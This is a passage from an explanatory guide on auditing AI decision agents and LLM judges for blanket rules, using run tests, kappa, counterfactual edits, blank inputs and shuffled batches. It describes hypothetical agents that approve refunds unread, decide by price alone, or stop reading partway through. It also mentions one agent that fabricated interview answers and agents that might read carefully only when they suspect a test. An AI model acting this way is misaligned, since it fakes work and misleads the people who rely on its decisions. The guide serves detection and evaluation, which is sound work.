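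Most people would guess a much lower figure than 21. Schilling notes that people who invent a sequence of coin tosses rarely include a run longer than four or five. Cutoffs from other fields are no more reliable. *Using heterogeneous sources of data and interpretability of prediction models* mentions a proposal to treat more than seven identical survey answers in a row as careless. An agent that judged every refund correctly would produce about eight runs that long in a single batch.

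The binomial test gives the probability of seeing so few refusals by chance. If each case independently has a chance q of refusal, the probability of no refusals in n cases is (1 − q)^n. At q = 0.15, that probability is 0.039 for 20 cases, which is suggestive at best, and about 1 in 8 billion for D's last 140 cases.

An auditor has to choose the stretch of cases before looking at the decisions. Schilling gives the example of a Monte Carlo roulette table where black came up 26 times in a row one night in 1913. The odds against that on any 26 spins named in advance are about 68 million to one, but a run of about that length was to be expected somewhere among all the fair spins in the history of roulette. Similarly, the figure of 0.039 applies to the last 20 refunds, or any other 20 that the auditor names beforehand. The chance of 20 approvals in a row somewhere among the 200 is about two in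 three. Even counting every possible starting point, the probability of D's streak is around one in a billion. Using fixed quarters avoids the problem, and the chance that a perfect reader would refuse none of the 50 cases in a given quarter is only about 3 in 10,000.

A lazy agent might also vary its answers in a regular way. *When Respondents Don't Care Anymore* (2023) describes a method that looks for repeated patterns of answers as well as runs of a single answer, then finds where in a questionnaire they begin. It should locate D's switch close to request 61. The method searches only for patterns no longer than the number of possible answers, because the researchers thought careless people were unlikely to bother with longer ones. With two possible decisions, it would miss an agent that refused every seventh request.

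### What the measures have found in people

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) applies run length to work that resembles the refund job. Three native speakers of Setswana, a language of southern Africa, labelled more than 3,500 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. Over seven batches of about 500 tweets, their agreement, measured with a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 to 0.60. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clear for two annotators and weak for the third.

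Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as a sign of labelling on autopilot. They may be right, but a constant rule would produce much longer runs. An annotator with an average run of 1.9 still changes label about every second tweet, and labels drawn at random in the proportions of the finished dataset would give an average run of about 1.6. A somewhat more lopsided mix of tweets, or a growing bias towards one label, could produce the same increase.

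The study also tested whether working faster made the labels worse. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but most of that drop came while agreement was still high, and agreement fell most sharply after speed had levelled off. The best predictor of agreement was whether the annotators had labelled a tweet at about the same time. Agreement was 0.98 when they labelled it within a minute of each other and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. Because the later batches stretched over more days, the study can't fully separate the effect of timing from that of fatigue.

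Run length also did poorly in Goldammer and colleagues' experiment. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rank a careless questionnaire above a careful one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Careless in the last third | Careless throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Bogus items | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Consistency between items with similar meanings | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Average response time | 0.69 | 0.91 |
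| Longest run | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Variability of answers | no better than chance | 0.60 |

The people in this experiment were imitating carelessness, and many evidently did so by varying their answers, so they were much harder to catch by their longest run of identical answers than an agent that approves everything. The ranking does fit the agent that made up answers to sixteen blank interview questions, since a planted question with a known answer might have exposed it. Combining all twelve measures that beat chance separated the partly careless questionnaires perfectly, but fitting twelve measures to 118 people probably makes the result look better than it is.

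### Uniform batches and unknown base rates

All the binomial figures so far hold only if the auditor knows how many requests deserve refusal. Without that knowledge, a long run of approvals may not be evidence of a blanket rule.

| Share that deserves refusal | Chance of no refusals in 20 cases | Chance of no refusals in 140 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.9% | about 1 in 8 billion |
| 5% | 36% | 0.08% |
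| 2% | 67% | 6% |
| 1% | 82% | 24% |

The rate could be 1% if the retailer's website screens requests first. A perfect reader would then have about a one-in-four chance of matching all of D's last 140 decisions.

Many survey researchers have made this mistake by removing respondents who "straightline", meaning they give the same answer to a whole series of questions. Reuning and Plutzer (2020), in *Valid vs. Invalid Straightlining*, argue that this is a logical fallacy, because carelessness is not the only cause of straightlining. A teenager who has never been bullied should answer "never" to every question about bullying. In the 2006 wave of a large American survey of health and retirement, removing everyone who gave identical answers to the five questions on life satisfaction would have excluded 1,198 people, or 16.4% of the sample. Reuning and Plutzer's simulations also showed that, under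 many common conditions, better questions produce more straightlining, because careful people's answers then follow their real opinions more closely. They leave open how to tell careful straightliners from careless ones. This is easier for an auditor than for a survey researcher, because the auditor already knows the right answer to a planted bad request.

Other statistics that don't use an answer key have the same weakness. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, calculated a standard reliability coefficient for an LLM judge's verdicts and got 0.5223. The same calculation on verdicts with no errors gave 0.5231. In simulations where the judge's error rate stayed the same, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on the mix of cases, so it reflected the cases far more than the judge.

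Checking a small sample by hand can supply the missing base rate. Suppose the auditor draws 50 requests at random from D's last 140 and finds that 8 should have been refused. The true share is then probably between 8% and 29%. Even at 8%, a run of 140 approvals would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 batches. The sample should come from the suspect stretch, because a retailer that exports its oldest requests first may have most of its late returns at one end of the folder.

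Ruling out chance doesn't prove that an agent used a blanket rule. An agent that read each request but applied a lenient threshold, refusing 6.5% of them, would approve 140 in a row about once in 12,000 batches, but one that refused only 1% would do so a quarter of the time. An agent unable to read the receipts could approve all 140 every time.

### Scoring against the answers

Once some answers are known, the auditor can check which requests the agent refused as well as how many. The class accuracies, the two shares that balanced accuracy averages, show this directly. Kappa takes a little more calculation:

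κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of decisions that are correct, and pₑ is the share that would be correct if the agent made the same numbers of approvals and refusals at random. D is right 89.5% of the time and approves 95.5% of requests. Its pₑ is 0.955 × 0.85 + 0.045 × 0.15, or about 0.82, so its kappa is 0.42.

| | Good requests approved | Bad requests refused | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
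| A | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| B | 80% | 20% | 0 |
| C | 90% | 90% | 0.67 |
| D | 100% | 30% | 0.42 |

Raw agreement is often much higher than kappa. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports gaps of 34 to 41 percentage points for 21 LLM judges on one benchmark.

Splitting the batch at request 60 distinguishes D from a mediocre but honest reader, who could also score 0.42. D's kappa is 1 before that point and 0 after it, whereas C's should be about 0.67 on both sides. B's kappa of 0 depends on how price relates to merit in the batch. In the variant where most bad requests are expensive, it rises to 0.66, almost the same as C's, and only the planted cases, which separate price from merit, bring it back to 0. Kappa and J are equal on those 16 cases, as they are on any set with equal numbers of good and bad requests.

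Collot and colleagues object that kappa falls towards zero when one answer is rare, even for a judge that handles the rare answer well. This well-known fault affects the lopsided batches where constant rules are most tempting. If only 2% of requests deserved refusal, C's kappa would fall from 0.67 to 0.24 while its J stayed at 0.80. An auditor who looked only at kappa might mistake C for something close to a blanket rule.

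Some researchers therefore use Gwet's AC1, which makes a smaller deduction for chance agreement when one label dominates. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026), for example, uses it to compare human and model judgments. AC1 is reasonable for studying agreement but bad for finding blanket rules. On the 200 refunds, A, which opened nothing, has an AC1 of 0.83, almost as high as the 0.86 for C, which read everything. The two class accuracies don't have this problem, so an auditor should report them alongside any other measures.

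### Reading the written reasons

Many agents write a short reason for each decision. If an agent has applied one rule to every case, its reasons may be nearly identical, and a simple program can check for that.

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compares the available measures and recommends reporting a few that overlap little. One is the compression ratio, the size of the combined text divided by its size after compression by a program such as gzip. Compression replaces repeated strings with short references, so repetitive text shrinks more and has a higher ratio. Another counts how often the same four-word sequences turn up in different texts. A third, Self-BLEU, scores the overlap in wording between pairs of texts.

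Length distorts most of these measures. In that comparison, news articles averaging 452 words had a compression ratio of 2.62, while GPT-4's 55-word summaries had a ratio of 2.36. By that measure the articles were more repetitive than the summaries, most likely because they were longer. An auditor should compare reasons of similar length or cut them all to the same length first.

Varied wording can also hide identical content. Suppose A writes "The blue jacket in order 4471 meets our return policy" for one request and "We are happy to refund the kettle from order 5102" for another. The two replies share hardly any words, but neither mentions a receipt, a date or a fault. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that current models tend to say similar things in different words. Comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent meaning,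 helps only partly, because the same study found that embeddings of whole responses captured content incompletely and form hardly at all.

Masking details specific to each case can reveal similarities between responses that those details hide. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared feedback on student essays from six language models with comments by 61 experienced teachers. The models' comments were 27–50% more similar to one another than the teachers' were. When the researchers replaced every quotation from an essay and every suggested rewording with a standard label, the difference grew to 48–59%, because more of the variety in the models' comments than in the teachers' had come from the students' own words. For refunds, the auditor would mask names, products, order numbers, dates and amounts.

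Repetition after masking is still weak evidence of a blanket rule. Tan and colleagues had screened out comments that were inaccurate or irrelevant to the essay, so the remaining comments did respond to the essays, but they were still similar. C's honest reasons would also look alike once masked, since a receipt and a return within 30 days justify most of its approvals. A fairer baseline is the reasons the same model gave when it received requests one at a time. The age of that baseline also matters, because *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* found that models became more repetitive on most measures between 2024 and 2026.

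A and C differ in whether the masked words included the decisive facts. The auditor can use a program to extract the receipt, the return date and the fault from each reason and compare them with the request. An order number doesn't count, because an agent can copy it from a file name. The return date appears only in that customer's request, so a correct date shows that the agent had it available when it wrote the reason.

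Citing the date doesn't show that the date decided the case. B could approve a $40 return because it is cheap, then look up the date and cite it. For the 136 cheap requests that deserve approval, every reason of this kind would be true. The 24 cheap requests that deserve refusal are more revealing, because B can justify approving them only by leaving out a decisive fact or getting one wrong. The auditor should therefore start with the reasons for planted cases that the agent got wrong.

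Gaps in the reasons for correct decisions are much harder to interpret. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how six models applied written rules to cases drawn from policies, contracts, regulations and basketball transactions. On average, 40.2% of the correct decisions came with incomplete grounds. One response rejected a claim because of a missed deadline, overlooking a valid waiver of that deadline. Rejecting the claim was correct, but the valid reason was lack of coverage. A response could also fail this strict standard by stopping at the first sufficient ground. "No receipt, so refused" might fail in the same way, although the retailer's policy requires no further reason.

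Zhao and colleagues also tested whether automatic evaluators could spot incomplete explanations among correct answers. The best of eighteen ranked a complete explanation above an incomplete one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model they trained for this task reached 69%. An auditor who asks an LLM judge whether 200 reasons look sound will therefore learn little, and will do better with a program that checks each cited date against the request.

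## Changing one fact to see whether the decision changes

To find out whether the return date cited in a written reason really decided the case, the auditor has to change the date and see whether the decision changes.

### The procedure

1. Pick a case and work out its correct decision.
2. List the facts that would each reverse that decision if they changed alone.
3. Copy the case and change one of those facts, so that the opposite decision becomes correct. This is a decisive edit. If a customer returned an undamaged kettle with a receipt on day 10, the copy might say day 45.
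4. Make a second copy with a harmless edit, a change of similar size that the task's criteria ignore, such as a price of $55 instead of $40.
5. Submit each copy in a fresh run of the batch, in the position that the original held.
6. Count the flips, meaning the copies that get a different decision from the original.

For the second step, the auditor can use a question from *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026): could changing only this piece of evidence, with every other fact and rule fixed, change the final decision? The answer depends on the policy, not the agent, so the auditor can work it out before running anything.

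The copies need fresh runs because an agent that saw both versions of the kettle request in one batch might compare them or treat one as a duplicate. They also need to keep the original's position. If the auditor moved a copy of request 150 to position 20, an agent like D would read the copy but not the original, and the effect of the move could be mistaken for an effect of the edit.

Giving every copy its own run is the cleanest design, but 40 cases with two copies each would need 80 runs in addition to the original. Putting eight copies in each run, all from different cases, reduces those 80 runs to ten.

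Half of the decisive edits should turn a good request bad, and half should turn a bad request good. If the auditor only deleted receipts from good requests, an agent that refuses anything with an empty field would seem to follow the policy. That agent would not change its decision when a late return was edited to be on time. The auditor should also record the direction of each change in decision, because an agent that approves the bad version of a request and refuses the good one has changed its decision without applying the policy.

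### The four agents

The net flip rate is the flip rate after decisive edits minus the flip rate after harmless edits. Suppose the auditor picks every fifth request, 40 in all, and makes one decisive and one harmless edit to each. Ten of the harmless edits move the price across $100, and the other 30 change details such as the color of the product. Suppose also that D now makes occasional mistakes on the requests it reads, as C does.

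| Agent | Flips after 40 decisive edits | Flips after 40 harmless edits | Net flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 0 | 10 | −25% |
| C | 34 | 2 | 80% |
| D | 10 | 1 | 22.5% |

B changes its decision on exactly the ten edits that move the price across $100. Its negative rate means it responds more to something the policy ignores than to anything the policy mentions, which suggests a one-feature rule. If no harmless edit had moved the price across $100, B would have scored 0 and 0, like A. The auditor would still know that B ignored the decisive facts, but not what it used instead. Harmless edits should therefore vary any feature an agent might use as a shortcut, including price, length and keywords.

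Decisive edits also expose B in the variant where most bad requests are expensive. Changing the return date doesn't change the price, so B's decision still never changes.

The positions of D's flips distinguish it from a mediocre reader, which could also produce a figure of 22.5%. Twelve of the 40 requests are in the first 60 positions. After a decisive edit, D flips on 10 of those 12 and on none of the other 28. C's 34 flips occur throughout the folder.

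The harmless edits are there to catch erratic agents. If an agent approved each request at random with 85% probability, two runs would disagree about a given request 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 25.5% of the time. It would therefore flip on about 10 of the 40 decisive edits, as many as D. It would also flip on about 10 of the harmless edits, so its net flip rate would be near zero. Ordinary variation between runs, which the next section covers, raises both counts in the same way.

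Merely disturbing the input can flip many decisions. *Why2Speak* (2026) altered the written reasoning a model used to make its decisions. Keeping only the first half of the reasoning changed 27.7% of decisions, while replacing all of it with neutral filler changed 40.3%. The paper attributes much of the raw flip rate to the disrupted format and estimates the effect of the content by comparing the two conditions. A clinical fault-injection study, described later, uses the same paired measure as the refund audit.

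The net flip rate is closely related to J. Suppose half of the original requests are good, and that the agent's mistakes are pure chance, so that it makes them independently on each copy. With TPR and FPR again the shares of good and bad requests that it approves,

decisive flip rate = TPR × (1 − FPR) + FPR × (1 − TPR)

harmless flip rate = TPR × (1 − TPR) + FPR × (1 − FPR)

Subtracting the second from the first gives (TPR − FPR)², or J². For C that would be 0.64, from about 33 flips on edits that should change the decision and 7 on harmless ones. C flipped on only 2 harmless edits, so most of its mistakes must come from something in the request, such as a smudged receipt, and recur whenever it sees that request. If every mistake recurred regardless of the edit, the net flip rate would equal J, which is 0.8 for C.

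### Where the method comes from

Software testers have long had to check programs without knowing the right output. In *Metamorphic Testing*, a 1998 report posted online in 2020, Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed building new tests from ones that a program had apparently passed. For example, a tester may not know the sine of 1.234 to a hundred digits, but does know that it must equal the sine of π − 1.234. If the program gives two different values, it has a bug.

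In *Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted the idea to language software. Their CheckList method includes invariance tests, in which an edit should not change the output, and directional expectation tests, in which an edit should change the output in a known direction. When they changed the place names in tweets about airlines, Google's sentiment analysis tool changed its prediction 20.8% of the time. When they added a phrase such as "You are lame", the tool rated 34.6% of the tweets noticeably more positive. Neither test required labeled tweets.

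The closest precedent for the decisive edit is the contrast set, a group of slightly altered versions of one test item, most of which have a different correct answer from the original. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) introduced contrast sets for ten datasets, and models scored up to 25% lower on them than on the original items. Under the paper's consistency measure, a model gets credit only if it answers every version in the set correctly, so a rule that always gives the same answer fails when the correct answers differ.

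Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. Failing one shows that a model doesn't follow the right boundary between answers, but passing doesn't show that it does, because nobody can test every variation. Likewise, C's 34 flips show that it used the facts the auditor changed in those requests, but they don't show how it handled the other 160.

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues applied both kinds of edit to LLM judges. S is the share of harmless edits that leave the verdict unchanged, and R is the share of decisive edits that change it. A judge that never changes its verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that always changes it has S = 0 and R = 1. The net flip rate, R + S − 1, is zero for both. That is enough to reject either judge but not to tell them apart, which is one reason Chen and colleagues insist on reporting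 two numbers. An auditor should likewise report both flip rates alongside the net rate.

The seven judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. A decisive edit, meaning one that should change the verdict, might extend a finding from one river basin to all basins or delete a "may". The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of decisive ones. They noticed a claim extended to a new domain 44.5% of the time and a deleted hedge 21% of the time.

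This gives a net flip rate of about 26%, close to D's, although these judges had no batch to skip. They were almost six times as likely to flip after a decisive edit as after a harmless one, so they were not following a constant rule. They missed fine distinctions, which an auditor who saw only the 26% could easily mistake for partial reading.

### How many pairs are enough

If an agent that reads its cases flips on at least half of the decisive edits, and its flips are independent, the chance that it never flips in 10 pairs is at most

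0.5^10 ≈ 0.001

Zero flips in ten pairs are therefore unlikely to come from an agent that reads each request. With 40 requests evenly spaced, each quarter of the folder contains ten pairs. D's decisions never flip in the last two quarters, a result that an agent reading each request would produce about once in a million audits.

The result depends mostly on the assumption that a judge that read everything would flip its decision in about half the pairs. That seems safe for an agent like the one in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), which answered questions from supplied evidence. That agent kept its answer after 92% of paraphrases and responded correctly to 69% of edits that changed or deleted what the evidence supported. But at the 31.9% flip rate that Chen and colleagues measured, a judge that read everything would show no flips in 10 pairs about 2% of the time.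 For pairs where the edit deletes a hedge, that chance is 9%, and the auditor would need 30 such pairs to bring it below 0.1%.

Seeing no flips also doesn't prove that the true flip rate is zero. After no flips in 10 pairs, the rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level, and after none in 40 it could be as high as 7%.

Finally, because an agent may decide once per run whether to read at all, the auditor should spread the pairs over several runs.

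### Deleting, swapping and blanking

The auditor can also delete a decisive fact instead of changing it, but it can be hard to decide what the agent should do then. The refund policy calls for a refusal when there is no receipt. If the return date is missing, though, the policy gives no answer for an undamaged item, so a careful agent would ask for it or refer the request to a person.

Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, tested three agents on 43 tasks that each called for one action. When the researchers made a decisive record unavailable, the agents still acted in 46.5–53.5% of attempts. In 22 of the tasks, the researchers also changed a field so that it violated a condition for acting. This reduced the share of attempts in which the agents acted by 54.5 to 70 percentage points, compared with 37.2 to 45.2 points when a record was missing.

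The agents' decisions did depend on the evidence, so they were biased towards acting on incomplete information rather than following a constant rule. In 65 of the 66 attempts where they acted without the record, they had called the tool that should have supplied it. An agent can evidently look for a fact, fail to find it and act anyway. For refunds, changing the date is therefore a better test of whether the decision depends on it than removing the date.

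An auditor can test an agent without inventing evidence by swapping the receipts, dates and fault reports of a good and a bad request, while leaving the customers' names and the prices unchanged. An agent that reads each request should reverse both decisions. If the first request is at position 30 and the second at 150, D reverses only its decision on the first. The swap doesn't change the proportion of bad requests in the batch, so an agent can't use that to detect the test. However, a swap changes several facts at once, so it can't show which one mattered.

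A blank case removes all the facts at once. If an agent approves a refund request that contains only an order number, nothing in the request can justify the approval. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to test LLM judges. Dark current is the signal that a light sensor gives in complete darkness. For a judge comparing two answers, it is the rate at which the judge prefers one when both are empty, contain only spaces, or are identical.

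Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, had a dark current of 0.667. It stated a preference in all 40 trials with empty answers and all 40 with only spaces, but in none of the 40 where the two answers had identical text. So it had a default for blank input that it did not apply to real answers. The 80 preferences amount to little more than two observations, because each kind of blank trial repeated one prompt.

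An agent that approves a blank refund request can reveal its default decision, but this doesn't prove that it uses the default on other requests. Refusing a blank request doesn't prove that the agent reads requests either, because a one-line script can detect an empty file. Blank input may also be so unlike normal input that the agent behaves differently for that reason alone. *MM-SCALE* (2026), which replaced images with gray patches and text with placeholders, gives this risk as a reason not to treat such tests as proof of what a model relies on internally.

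### A ladder of worsening versions

A single decisive edit may be too small to change a lenient agent's decision. The lenient agent described earlier approves 18 of the 30 bad requests, so it will often approve the request even when the return date changes from day 10 to day 45. The auditor can make five versions of the kettle request, with returns on days 10, 29, 31, 60 and 300, and submit each in its own run. C should approve the first two and refuse the rest. The lenient agent might approve the first four and refuse the last. A approves all five, so this test distinguishes it from any agent whose threshold is below 300 days.

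Usami and colleagues use a similar ladder alongside their blank inputs. For each of ten tasks, they wrote answers of similar length that met between zero and five of five requirements, and each answer met every requirement that the one below it met. The judge compared two answers at a time and could declare a tie. A judge that always declares a tie has a perfect dark current of zero, but it never picks the better answer on the ladder.

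Their later experiment with 102 benchmark tasks shows why a blank-input test should be used together with this one. When told to be strict about preferring one answer, Qwen2.5-32B never preferred either of two identical answers. But it chose the answer that the benchmark labelled better in only 120 of 204 comparisons and declared a tie in 67. Under neutral instructions, it chose the better answer 168 times and declared a tie once. The strict instructions biased the judge towards ties, though it did not follow a constant rule, and it would have passed a test that used only identical answers.

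An agent's probabilities can shift even when its yes-or-no decision stays the same. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) tested how a new fact, such as being a caregiver, affected models' choices between two people in medical allocation. DeepSeek V4 Flash's probabilities shifted more in response to that fact than any other model's did to any fact in the study. But it changed its choice only 19% of the time, compared with 81% for GPT-5-mini, because its probabilities often started too far from 50% to cross it. If the refund agent can give a probability that each request deserves approval, the auditor should record that too. If the probability shifts after decisive edits but not after harmless ones, that is evidence against a constant rule, even if the agent approves every request.

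### Applying the test to automatic checks

The same test works on the programs that check an agent's actions. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) studies how to tell which rules a program can enforce. A program can check whether logs are retained for twenty-four months, but not whether a disclosure is adequate. The paper's procedure, COVER, first asks four models which rules are checkable, then has a model write a check for each rule. It accepts a check only if changing a field in some record changes the result and rewording the record does not. The check must also rely on fields that the agent can't write, because a refund check that read a "receipt seen" box ticked by the agent would only repeat the agent's claim.

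Rhodes first tried admitting checks that agreed with an LLM judge. For 38 of 173 rules, the judge's verdict never varied, so a check could agree perfectly by always returning the same answer. Among the admitted rules whose verdicts varied, only 66.7% were truly checkable, little better than the 62.2% expected from picking such rules at random.

COVER did better on 73 rules for a credit agent, tested against 36 invented records. The panel of models had unanimously accepted 41 of the rules, but 7 of those were not really checkable, and COVER rejected 5 of the 7. When a check had to hold on only half of the reworded records, 66.7% of the admitted rules were truly checkable, about the same as in the whole set. Requiring it to hold on all of them raised the figure to 85%. But COVER admitted only 20 rules in all, so it left many more for a judge to handle.

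A check that passes may cover only part of its rule. In one case, the rule had three clauses and the check tested only one. Similarly, a refund agent that looks only at receipts would change its decision on every receipt edit while ignoring dates and faults. The auditor should spread the decisive edits across receipts, dates and faults, and count the changed decisions separately for each.

### When the edits mislead

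The most common mistake is to leave a contradiction in the file. For example, the auditor changes the return date to day 45, but the customer's message still mentions buying the kettle last week. An agent that reads carefully and relies on the message will keep approving, so it will appear to ignore the date. Another agent may refuse because the file is inconsistent, which looks like a response to the date. Contradictions also make decisions less stable. When researchers repeatedly ran the form-filling agent in *AutoOnboarder* (2026), forms with contradictory fields were among those where its behavior changed most often.

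Automatic editing makes this more likely. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) describes an early prototype that chose which medical measurements to alter by matching keywords in a model's reasoning, so it treated frequently mentioned measurements as decisive. The researchers later trained their editing model to check whether the remaining evidence still supported the original decision. The auditor should search the whole refund request, including the photographs and any messages, for the old date.

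An edit meant to be harmless can also change the correct answer. Chen and colleagues had three people label 478 edited claims. Of the 288 edits meant to be decisive, 246 were, but only 96 of the 190 meant to be harmless were usable. Nearly all the losses came from edits that made a claim longer. A phrase such as "as is well known" looks like padding but adds an assertion that the evidence may not support. Without the labelling, a judge that correctly responded to those words would have looked erratic.

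If an edit looks artificial, the agent may suspect a test and read that one case carefully. A would then refuse the edited request and go on approving the rest unread. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026), people reviewed 100 pieces of evidence that GPT-4o had helped to alter. They judged 92 free of obvious artifacts and 88 consistent with the intended label. If 12% of decisive edits don't reverse the correct answer, a perfect reader will change its decision on only 88% of them. Swapping in real evidence helps with the artifacts, and so does giving harmless edits the same format and wording as decisive ones. The auditor should also finalize the edits before seeing any decisions, since Gardner and colleagues warn that watching a model's outputs while writing edits biases the edits towards that model's quirks.

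Some facts matter only in combination. The refund policy requires a receipt and either a prompt return or a fault, so which facts can reverse the decision on their own depends on the case.

| Receipt | Within 30 days | Faulty | Correct decision | Facts that reverse it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Approve | Receipt, date |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Approve | Receipt |
| Yes | No | Yes | Approve | Receipt, fault |
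| Yes | No | No | Refuse | Date, fault |
| No | Yes | No | Refuse | Receipt |
| No | Yes | Yes | Refuse | Receipt |
| No | No | Yes | Refuse | Receipt |
| No | No | No | Refuse | None |

Moving the return date of a faulty kettle from day 10 to day 45 should not change the decision, because the fault still justifies the refund. An auditor who counted this as a decisive edit would penalize an agent for correctly approving the refund. It is a good harmless edit, though, because an agent that looks only at dates will change its decision. The request in the last row needs two changes before it deserves approval.

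Real policies can be more complicated. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines an airline rule that compensates customers who want to change or cancel a delayed flight, provided they have silver or gold membership, travel insurance or a business-class ticket. In one test case, the customer flew business but had not clearly asked to change or cancel. The reference answer was that no compensation was due, solely because the customer lacked silver or gold membership. Changing this customer's membership to gold would test nothing, because the business-class ticket already met the membership, insurance or ticket condition. The auditor would have to change the customer's request instead.

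When an agent doesn't change its decision after a fact changes, weak ability is the hardest explanation to exclude. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six models on 3,405 pairs of insurance claims that differed in controlled facts. When the new facts required a model to change a judgment it had originally got right, it got the new judgment wrong 29–40% of the time. The models did better on individual rules than on the broader judgments that combined them. Because they made most of the required changes, the errors came from an inability to work out the consequences of a new fact, not from a blanket rule. A refund agent might recognize that a return was late but fail to apply the rule that late returns get no refund. Asking it to state whether each return was on time, as well as its decision, would help to locate the error.

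As with planted cases, the auditor can first give each version by itself to a fresh copy of the agent. The auditor should exclude pairs on which the agent doesn't usually flip even then. For the remaining pairs, this gives some support to the assumption that the agent flips at least half the time.

In Lin and colleagues' tests, three agents were right at least 95% of the time when asked only whether a fixed action should go ahead. On the same cases, they succeeded at most 52% of the time when they had to gather the evidence and act themselves. The second task also requires finding the records and entering the action correctly, so ignoring evidence doesn't explain the whole gap. The auditor should therefore present the single refund requests in the same form as the batch, with the same files to open and the same tools for entering a decision.

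## Repeating, reordering and regrouping the cases

Blanket rules pass the test of giving an agent the same cases twice, which is appealing as a first test because it needs no answer key. If the retailer submits the 200 refund requests again, Agents A and B decide every one as before. So does D, which reads the same first 60 requests. Suppose that C changes its decision on 8 requests, four in each direction, and so repeats itself 96% of the time. Ranking the agents by consistency would put C last, although it is the only one that judged every request individually.

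Consistency is therefore evidence only when paired with a test of whether decisions respond to the facts, such as the net flip rate. C's net flip rate was 80%, A's was zero and B's was negative.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) measured how consistently two small LLM judges scored answers and how well their scores matched human ratings. Each judge scored 300 answers written by GPT-2, an old, weak model, from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Yet their scores correlated only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively, with the average of nine human raters, who agreed closely with one another. LLaMA-3-8B, the more consistent judge, was further from the human scores and overrated the answers by 23 points on average.

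Neither judge followed a constant rule. LLaMA-3-8B's scores had a correlation of 0.592 with human scores on factual questions and 0.026 on mathematics, which looks like leniency combined with an inability to check the harder answers. The two judges also agreed with each other more than either agreed with people, so a second model's agreement is weak confirmation too.

Repeated runs are still useful because they show how many decisions change when the cases stay the same. Any effect found by the other checks has to be larger than that. Repeated runs can also catch an agent that applies a blanket rule only sometimes. If eight of ten runs produce about 44 refusals each and the other two produce none, the agent probably stopped judging case by case in those two. The auditor should therefore look at the number of refusals in each run as well as the average agreement.

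### Duplicates and shuffles

Within a single run, an auditor can place the same bad request in the folder twice, once near the front and once near the back. D refuses the copy at position 20 and approves the one at position 150. One split pair could be ordinary inconsistency, but if C splits 4% of pairs independently, it would split five out of five only about once in ten million audits.

The copies need different names and order numbers, because a second claim for the same kettle is suspicious in itself and an agent that recognizes the duplicate may copy its earlier decision. The request also has to be a bad one, because D approves a good request at any position in the sequence.

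Shuffling the whole folder moves every request at once. In its original form, D makes no mistakes on the requests it reads, and it refuses 9 of them in the first order. Because D reads only 30% of the positions, a random shuffle turns about seven in ten of those refusals into approvals. The shuffle also moves about six bad requests that D had approved unread to the front, where D refuses them.

| Agent | Same order again: decisions unchanged | Shuffled: decisions unchanged | Shuffled: refusals that remain refusals |
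|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | none to test |
| B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| C | 96% | 96% | 91% |
| D | 100% | 94% | 30% |

C's figures assume that the order of the requests doesn't affect its decisions, which may be too generous. The refusals clearly separate C from D, but even with that assumption the share of unchanged decisions barely does, because most requests are good and D approves those in any position.

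Shuffling the requests can also show whether D's long run of approvals was just a stretch of good requests. If D refuses a request at position 20 but approves the same request at position 150, the base rate can't explain the difference. After several shuffles, the auditor can plot refusals against position, and D's will all fall in the first 60 positions. But if no request in the folder deserves refusal, D will approve everything in every order, and shuffling can't show whether it is still judging each request.

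The shuffle has to change the order in which the agent reads the requests. An agent that opens files alphabetically will ignore the order of the list, so the auditor should rename the files as well.

Models that read every case also change some decisions when the cases are reordered. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) tested models that score several text passages in one prompt and keep those that pass a score threshold. Five trained scorers ranked passages almost equally well, but when the passages came in a different order, the sets they kept overlapped by only 0.66 to 0.84. Extra training that penalized a model for scoring a passage differently in different orders reduced the problem without making the rankings worse. Checking the rankings is necessary because a model could avoid the penalty entirely by giving every passage the same score.

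### When the neighbours change the decision

A shuffle changes both a case's position and the cases that come before it. Regrouping also changes which cases share the batch. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, separated these effects in nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models rated the harm in social-media comments and graded short answers to science questions, and the five smaller ones also predicted the star ratings of reviews. Each task had 2,000 items. The models judged every item alone and in batches of 25, using three random groupings. The researchers then turned each rating into a yes-or-no decision, such as whether an answer was correct.

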